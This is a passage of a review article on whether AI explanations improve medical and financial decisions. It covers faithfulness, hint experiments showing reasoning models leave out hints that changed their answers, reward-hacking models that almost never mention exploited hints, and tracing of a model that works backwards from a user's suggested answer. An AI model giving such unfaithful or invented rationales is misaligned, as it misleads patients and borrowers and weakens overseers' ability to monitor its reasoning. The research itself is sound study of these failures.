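# Do AI explanations help people make high-stakes decisions? Evidence from medicine and finance

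## What an explanation is supposed to do for the person deciding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that give advice can also give reasons for it. Diagnostic software can mark the part of a scan behind its finding, a lender's scoring program can list what counted against an applicant, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write out reasons in prose. Much of the work in explainable AI (XAI), the field that studies such reasons, starts from the hope that people who see the reasons for a piece of advice will decide better than people who see only the advice. The evidence is mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compared results from 25 earlier papers and found that explanations mostly did no better than simpler aids, such as showing the system's confidence, and could make people trust the system even when it was wrong.

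A radiologist is reading the chest scan of a 61-year-old smoker who has coughed for two months. She is inclined to call the shadow in the upper right lung an infection. An AI program diagnoses lung cancer and lists its reasons: the shadow has ragged edges, the patient has had no fever, and antibiotics made no difference. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put radiologists in roughly this position (see "Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning"). What should the reasons change about her judgment?

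Suppose a doctor suspects an infection, and a program gives a different diagnosis along with its reasons. Those reasons should make her more likely to change her mind if the program is right, and more likely to notice the mistake if it is wrong. She might look again and see that the edges of the abnormality are smooth, for example, or find a fever recorded in the patient's file. Reasons that make her more likely to accept the program's diagnosis whether it is right or wrong are much less useful, since her head of department could get the same effect by telling her to trust the program.

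### The kinds of explanation

Six kinds come up in studies of medical and financial advice.

- A heat map colours the parts of an image or text that counted most towards the answer. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer detector whose highlighting falls on an artefact outside the lung, which ought to worry any doctor who sees it.
- A list of weighted factors gives each input a number for its pull on the result. A credit model might show two missed payments at −30 points and ten years in the same job at +12.
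- Similar past cases give the user something to compare with. *AI co-pilot* describes a search tool that retrieves similar chest scans for trainee radiologists.
- A counterfactual names a change in the input that would have changed the answer: "you would have been accepted if you had asked for €8,000 instead of €12,000".
- A free-text rationale, or just rationale, consists of written reasons for the answer, like the three under the radiologist's diagnosis.
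- A chain of thought is text in which a language model works step by step towards its answer. For the same scan it might start from the patient's age, describe the shadow, rule out infection and tuberculosis, and only then arrive at cancer.

A rationale and a chain of thought can look identical on a screen, but they are produced at different times. The chain of thought comes before the answer. According to Spitzer and colleagues, researchers originally introduced it as a prompting method that improved language models' performance on complex problems. An explanation produced after the answer is called post-hoc, and sometimes a different model writes it. Many heat maps and factor lists are also post-hoc, because a separate procedure probes the finished model and computes an approximation of what it did.

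### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind a model's answer, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a nurse a car loan because of her postcode. A letter citing her short employment record would be plausible, since banks do consider employment records, but unfaithful, since hers didn't affect the result. A letter citing the last two digits of her postcode would be faithful but implausible, and most readers would assume a clerical error. Neither letter settles whether the refusal was right, because the nurse may be a poor risk whatever reason the bank gives. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) accordingly defines plausibility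 independently of whether the model was correct.

It is easy to generate explanations that sound plausible but may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing in that training ties its sentences to the model whose decision they are supposed to explain. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

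So tests of faithfulness have to change the model or its input. One common test erases the words that a heat map marks as important and checks whether the answer changes. Another scrambles the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that with some methods it doesn't, in which case the explanation cannot have explained anything about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every test, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses something. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

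### A true report or an argument to check

An explanation can justify trust if it is faithful, at least to a useful degree, to how the system reached its answer. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes such trust as arising when the user understands the system's actual reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning on the matter. Someone who learns that a text classifier's verdict depended on the number of commas can discount it without knowing the right answer. The nurse could complain if she learned about the postcode.

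American credit rules require this sort of report. Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, a lender's stated reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. An applicant can therefore receive accurate reasons and still be unable to tell whether the refusal made sense.

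The other basis for justified trust is an argument that the user can check. Fok and Weld argue for this with the example of an AI that answers whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Given only a yes or no, a person can believe the answer, ignore it, or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a well-known class in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

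Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. They point out that people, too, often solve a problem by intuition and build the justification afterwards, and that this justification can still be a good argument. They grant, though, that faithful explanations may teach a user over time what a system is good at.

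This route requires a competent user and an explanation whose content can be checked. In the maze, competence means little more than knowing that walls block the way, but in medicine it means years of training. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues observe that if a task needs expert knowledge, a layperson gains no such trust from even the simplest and most transparent model, because he doesn't know what good reasoning on the task looks like. Fok and Weld show why the content matters with two explanations that both highlight text. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia lets the user verify the answer. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise from the opening paragraph isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to criticise the film.

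Checking is also often one-sided, because a bad argument doesn't prove the answer wrong. If a drawn path crosses a wall, another path may still exist, so the answer "yes" could be right. Fok and Weld conjecture that when a user has to choose among options, reasons for only one of them are not enough. For example, if the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, the shortest paths to all three would answer the question, but a path to the recommended exit alone is little help. The conjecture fits the radiologist's situation, since ragged edges may be evidence of cancer but don't show her how often an infection looks the same.

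In five of the 29 tasks Fok and Weld compared, people given explained advice outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, and the explanation could account for the improvement. By their classification, the explanation in all five let the user verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so it supports the idea that verifiable explanations help without really testing it. Some answers also can't be verified when the decision is made. Whether a borrower will repay, for example, depends partly on future events.

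US medical software rules rely on the argument that an explanation lets professionals check a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion is that the software should enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely primarily on them. Professionals need time for such a review, and the National Law Review reports that, when applying this criterion, the agency will now consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is.

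Jacovi and Goldberg seem to disagree with Fok and Weld about how much faithfulness matters. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the model's. In that case, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. But the judge, unlike the person with the maze, cannot check the prediction. An unfaithful explanation does little harm to the decision at hand when the user can check the argument. A user who can't check it has no way to tell a faithful explanation from a persuasive invention, though only the faithful one gives any grounds for trust.

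### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so one can occur without the other. For example, a doctor may dislike a program but follow it because the clinic is full. For each piece of advice, reliance has four possible outcomes.

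| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overreliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Trust is justified when users mostly accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice.

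The labels work for rates over many decisions but can mislead about a single one. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and has an adviser who is right 99.999% of the time. Following that adviser is sensible, but when it errs, the table still records overreliance.

People's answers about how far they trust a system are a poor guide to how they use its advice, though many studies rely on them because asking is much easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people went along with the AI's advice. Even if the scores had matched people's behavior perfectly, they would not have answered the main question of whether the advice deserved that trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review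 of 22 experiments, noting that someone may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose a better test, which is to measure trust, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. If trust doesn't change, it wasn't a response to the system's quality. Experiments that mix wrong advice with right do something similar. If all the advice were right, a participant who accepted it without reading it would get a perfect score, and an explanation that encouraged this would appear to help.

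An experiment also needs a group that sees the recommendation without reasons. Otherwise, researchers credit the explanation with the benefit of having the AI's answer. In three of the 29 tasks that Fok and Weld list, people who received explained advice did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Warren and colleagues used a similar control condition, in which the text only restated the system's verdict and its certainty.

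In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants also answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. If only the final answer is recorded, someone who already had the right answer and then saw correct advice will appear to have followed it, even though the advice made no difference.

An average improvement in decisions can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

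### The break-even accuracy

A little algebra shows how an explanation can raise average accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Compare users who see an explanation with users who see the same recommendation without reasons. Say the explanation adds g percentage points to users' accuracy when the AI is right, and costs them h points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

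p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × h, and rearranging gives

p > h / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, the share of cases in which the AI must be right for the explanation's gains to cover its losses.

In an invented example, users get 80% of cases correct without an explanation and 88% with one when the advice is right, so g is 8. When the advice is wrong, they get 45% correct without an explanation and 25% with one, so h is 20. The break-even accuracy is then 20/28, or about 71%.

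| AI is right in | Users without explanation | Users with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of cases | 67.8% correct | 66.0% correct | −1.8 |
| 80% of cases | 73.0% correct | 75.4% correct | +2.4 |
| 90% of cases | 76.5% correct | 81.7% correct | +5.2 |

The same explanation harms the same users when they work with the weakest system and helps them when they work with either of the other two. In the middle row, users with the explanation still do worse than the AI would alone.

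An explanation that only persuades might make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, whether that answer is right or wrong. Then g and h are both 10 and the break-even accuracy is 50%, so the explanation will look helpful on average with any AI that is right more than half the time. An explanation that helped people catch errors would also raise their accuracy when the advice was wrong, making h negative. As long as it did no harm when the advice was right, there would be no break-even point.

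The formula so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, which in medicine they rarely are. Let each mistake that the explanation prevents when the AI is right have cost B, and each mistake that it adds when the AI is wrong have cost C. The condition becomes

p > (h × C) / (g × B + h × C)

In this example, g is still 8 and h is still 20, and the program judges moles and errs only by calling melanomas harmless. The explanation therefore adds missed cancers and prevents needless biopsies. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as a needless biopsy (a real ratio would probably be higher), the break-even accuracy rises from 71% to about 93%. With a program that is right 80% of the time, the explanation would prevent 6.4 needless biopsies per hundred patients and add four missed melanomas, and average accuracy would still rise by 2.4 points. If the prevented mistakes were instead five times as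 bad as the added ones, the break-even accuracy would fall to 33%.

Both g and h vary with the users and the cases, and they may change once people learn how often a system is wrong. Readers can estimate them only if a study reports its results separately for right and wrong advice.

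## Hint experiments: when the stated reasoning leaves out what decided the answer

Many people who build medical AI assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, found that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Hint experiments test that assumption. Researchers add a clue to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they know the clue affected the answer, and they check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

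### How the test works

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about a rash and picks option B. Researchers then ask the same question with one added sentence: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." This time the model picks D. Only that sentence was new, so it probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. A chain of thought that covers only the colour and spread of the rash leaves out what decided the answer.

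If the model stays with B or switches to A or C, the researchers exclude the case because there is no sign that the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose researchers add a hint to each of 1,000 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 300 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 75 of those 300, so it scores 25%. The other 225 explanations leave out the deciding factor, but they are 225 out of 1,000, and all of them come from questions with an added hint. The score therefore doesn't show that three quarters of all the model's explanations leave out the deciding factor.

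Some of the 300 answers might have changed without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) correct for this by assuming that an answer which changes by chance is equally likely to land on any of the other options. Suppose 40 other answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. That is about 20 per option, so about 20 of the 300 probably reached the hinted option by chance too. The hint then accounts for 280 switches, and the score rises to 75 out of 280, or 27%. The assumption is poor when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that first answered wrongly is more likely to switch to the right answer than to another wrong one.

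### The experiments of 2023 and 2025

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts in several ways. Some prompts began with worked examples whose correct answers were in a telltale position, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted systematically towards the suggested option, but the stated reasoning left out the cause.

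Those models wrote out their steps because a prompt asked them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that these chains of thought were more faithful. When a cue such as the professor's opinion changed its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

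Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then ran a broader test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint and took questions from two standard collections, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects including medicine, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a thorough explanation is an honest one. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning, and found that those models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

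### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Two models are too few to show whether the problem is general. In early 2026, Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. He asked each one 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint moved the answer to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of those cases.

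| Hint | What the prompt adds | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags label this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
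| Stolen answer key | Unauthorised access has revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint always put the wrong option first. It caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison.

Models acknowledged the two hints that apply social pressure least often and the two that involve breaking rules most often. Young had predicted that they would acknowledge subtle hints least often. He suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations but not to report deferring to an expert. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary the training.

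Differences between models were as large. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 84.9%, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash 39.7%. Model size explained almost none of this variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model acknowledged a larger share than the older one, which is mildly encouraging, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend.

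A model with a higher acknowledgement rate can still have more hidden influences on its answers. When written hints changed its answer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 68.3% of the time, far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash. On the same questions, though, the hints changed Qwen's answer 1,308 times and Seed's 612 times, which leaves about 415 unacknowledged changes for Qwen and 369 for Seed. Someone choosing between the two for a clinic would want to know both how often outside suggestions change a model's answers and how often its reasoning mentions them.

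DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. For example, Chen and colleagues hid the grading hint in a snippet of code, while Young stated it in plain English. He also didn't correct his rates for chance, though he set the models to minimize random variation.

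### The thinking text and the answer people read

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought, often called its thinking, and then a final answer. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Patients and borrowers mostly read the final answer, which may come with its own rationale.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same experiment where a model had given the hint's wrong answer. It searched each text for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

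| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and final answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So someone who read the thinking could have found a trace of the hint in most cases, while someone who saw only the final answer could have found one in about a third. The gap was widest for Step-3.5-Flash, where the keywords appeared only in the thinking in 94.7% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B followed at 93.0%, and none of its final answers contained a keyword. These two models had scored well when Claude Sonnet 4 judged their reasoning, so a model can look open to a researcher even when its users can't see what influenced its answer. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest gaps, at 19.6% and 23.7%.

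The ranking of the hints also changed. The professor's opinion appeared in both the thinking and the answer in 58.8% of the cases where a model followed it, more often than any other hint. References to an earlier answer were the most likely to appear in the thinking but not in the answer (72.2%), followed by the stolen answer key (62.7%).

The figure of 55.4% sounds worse than it is, because many of the final answers were a single letter. The prompt had asked the model to select one option, and an answer of just "C" gives no reasons that could mislead. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that most of the omissions in the models with the widest gaps were of this kind. He doesn't report how often omissions occurred in answers that did give reasons, which is the number that matters most for a written rationale.

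The keyword search can also produce accidental matches. Its keywords included "consistent" for references to an earlier answer and "source" for the metadata hint. A model answering a medical question may well write that a symptom is consistent with diabetes. Accidental matches are much more likely in a long chain of thought than in a one-letter answer, so they probably make the gap look larger.

Some of the cases Young read were worse than omissions. One question concerned diabetes and urinary catheters. In its thinking, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, an increased risk of infection. But it chose the hinted option D, that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. In its final answer, it argued that diabetes makes people pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals. According to Young, this argument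 appeared nowhere in the thinking. A patient would have read a physiological argument for an answer that the model had chosen for another reason.

That rationale is unfaithful in a stronger sense than one that only leaves something out, but a urologist could still check its claim about mineral deposits.

Users of commercial products often see less of a model's thinking than Young did. He tested no proprietary models, and notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini expose their thinking in different ways and process it to varying degrees before showing it. Many recent versions return only a summary, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentioned, so users can't conclude much about the summary from a good score for the full chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its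 earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model switches to the professor's answer and writes that the professor suggested B, but that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. It is hard to say whether this acknowledges the hint, because the text mentions the professor's opinion but presents it as a coincidence, when the experiment suggests that it changed the answer.

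Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much turns on such cases. He applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switches. A list of word patterns counted 74.4% as acknowledged. A combination of those patterns with a panel of three language models, which judged whatever the patterns had missed, counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which he asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. (The first number is the shakiest. Young's separate results for each kind of hint imply about 82% for the word patterns.)

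The two methods differed most on the professor's opinion. The combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. Of the 2,034 switches, the combined method alone counted 883 as acknowledged, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted only two. The methods were therefore applying different standards. The combined method counted text that referred to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted text that presented his opinion as a reason.

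The choice of method also affects which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts. The top and bottom of the table are fairly consistent, so it's reasonable to believe that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledges hints more often than Seed-1.6-Flash. The figures aren't reliable enough to choose between two models in the middle.

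The stricter standard seems right for someone who wants a true report, because a reader who is told that the professor merely happened to agree has been misinformed. Still, a bare mention is better than nothing, because it alerts the reader that the model had seen an outside opinion.

None of the three classifiers is definitive, because they all use only the text and Young had no human judgements to check them against. But even by the most lenient one, about one switch in six goes unacknowledged, although Young describes the hints as more explicit than those in the earlier work.

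### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

A chain of thought might leave out a hint and still be accurate about everything it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness, since any short account of a model's calculations has to leave some of them out.

They first repeated the usual test with three small models and found that in at least 80% of the switches, the model did not acknowledge the hint. In one of their other tests on those cases, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60% in one.

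Another test separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. The hint might act directly, whatever the model writes, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, Zaman and Srivastava took the reasoning that a model had written with the hint in view and attached it to the original question, without the hint. The indirect effect is

P(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written without it)

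Here P is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. If the hint had already fixed the answer before the model wrote its reasoning, swapping the reasoning would have an effect of zero. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint also affected the answer directly, and whether the direct effect or the effect through the reasoning was larger depended on the model and the task.

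This is good evidence that a chain of thought can influence the answer while omitting the hint, but that is less reassuring for someone reading the reasoning. If the professor's opinion affects the answer through the reasoning, it may do so by influencing which considerations the model writes down, and the result looks like an independent argument for the professor's answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes along the way, and that the resulting text is plausible enough that looking for logical holes may not expose the influence.

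Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely it was that at least one in a batch of 16 would mention the hint. For Google's small model Gemma 3, with the professor's opinion as the hint, the probability was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also reach 89%, because 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and the extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were metadata tags or visual markers. Patients also usually get only one explanation and have no reason to ask for more.

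Another weakness of their study, which they report themselves, is that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the first of these tests on the cases where no word of the hint appeared in the reasoning, and the conclusions held.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models, even though people can't take everything in it at face value. METR suggests thinking of the text more as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult tasks than as a story about its reasoning. Dhoot (2026) offers some support for this in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which finds that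 reasoning is more informative when the task requires it (see "Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation").

METR's argument may well be right about developers, who can read thousands of full transcripts and need to catch only some of the problems in them, but a borrower has only one final answer about one loan.

### Reading the rationale as a report

The experiments are artificial. People who ask a chatbot medical questions don't claim to have broken into an answer-key database, and their questions rarely come with four options. All of Young's hints also pointed to wrong answers, so his results don show how models respond to correct hints. Separate tests are needed to find out whether rationales also leave out the ordinary facts of a patient's or client's case (see "Do medical and financial rationales name the facts that moved the answer?").

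Two of the hints do have everyday equivalents, though. Patients mention what their doctor suspects, and borrowers return to a conversation in which the program has already recommended something. Under the stricter judge, these two kinds of hint were acknowledged least often in the models' reasoning.

Suppose a woman describes a rash to a chatbot and adds that her sister, a nurse, thinks it is shingles. The chatbot says it is shingles because the rash is on one side of her body, it burns, and she is 63. These reasons may all be true and relevant, but if she reads them as a report of how the chatbot reached its answer, she will think that two independent opinions agree. If her sister's remark changed the answer, she is counting one opinion twice. The same thing can happen to a borrower who tells a chatbot which mortgage his broker prefers.

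The rationale doesn't mention the sister, but that should reassure the woman only a little. In the invented numbers from the start of this section, the hint decided 300 answers out of 1,000, and the reasoning didn't mention it in 225 of those. If the reasoning never mentions a hint that made no difference, 925 answers come without a mention, and the hint decided 225 of them, or 24%. Reading a rationale that doesn't mention the hint would therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it decided the answer only from 30% to 24%. If the reasoning mentioned 70% of the hints that mattered, close to the average in *Lie to Me*, the figure would fall to 11%. That would be a useful reduction, but it relies on her seeing the full chain of thought.

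This kind of error is even more serious for a lender that must tell applicants which factors it actually considered. The lender shouldn't copy those factors from a chain of thought without checking them against the model's behaviour.

The woman can do her own rough check by starting a new conversation, describing the rash again without mentioning her sister, and seeing whether the answer is still shingles. Repeating the check would be sensible, since answers can vary by chance.

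## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation

In hint experiments, researchers change the question and observe the effect on the answer. A more direct method is to examine the model's internal computation and compare it with the model's explanation. In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59.

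### How the model gets 95

To add 36 and 59, schoolchildren learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two calculations in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves, as if from a memorised table, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

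The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations, so it hadn't switched to the method it described.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But it is unfaithful as a report of the computation, because it leaves out the estimate and describes a carrying step that doesn't appear in the trace. It is still an excellent argument that the answer is 95, because anyone who can add can check it.

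The difference would matter to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit should get 105 if its estimate is above 100, a mistake there would be no reason to expect if it used the school method.

### How the tracing works

A language model processes text through many layers of simple units called neurons. Most neurons are involved in several unrelated tasks, so examining them one at a time reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to imitate the neurons. It has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a symptom.

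Researchers name a feature by looking at what activates it. For arithmetic, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 has a fairly clear role. They then calculate how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses the other features and the final answer. Finally, they remove the weak links and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main steps, which they call an attribution graph.

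The diagram describes the substitute network, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers turned down the features for Texas and turned up those for California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state to work out its answer.

In similar tests on the sum, suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was what adding 9 and 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92, so the account isn't exact.

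The model also used the lookup for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted that the volume had appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the lookup with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even for those prompts, it captures only a small part of what the model does, and they chose the published examples because the method had worked on them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

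The checks don't always succeed either. In another example, the model seemed to choose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines that result and reports that inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word in 70% of 25 randomly chosen poems. It also notes that the original study doesn't document how strongly the researchers had turned the feature up. Still, the method has spread beyond one company. Neuronpedia, a site for this kind of research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others.

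Tracing can show that a model's explanation of a particular answer was wrong, but not how often explanations are wrong, because the prompts that can be traced may not be typical.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4.

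The text reads like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's result. In the trace, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one. (A calculator set to radians gives about 0.755.)

On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model actually computed the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though it second-guessed itself somewhat.

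The cosine example shows a suggestion shaping the reasoning one step before the answer, which hint experiments can only infer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, and they had a good idea of what they would find. The trace also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion.

The researchers' medical examples are more encouraging. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked to name one more symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were indeed active before the word appeared, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion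 became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

The evidence was less clear in another case, involving a 45-year-old man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model chose to ask about chest pain, and its rationale was that the answer would change how urgently he needed care. Features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, did make the model more likely to choose chest pain, but the man's listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether urgency had influenced the choice, though a doctor reading the rationale would naturally assume that it had.

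### Why the explanation and the calculation can differ

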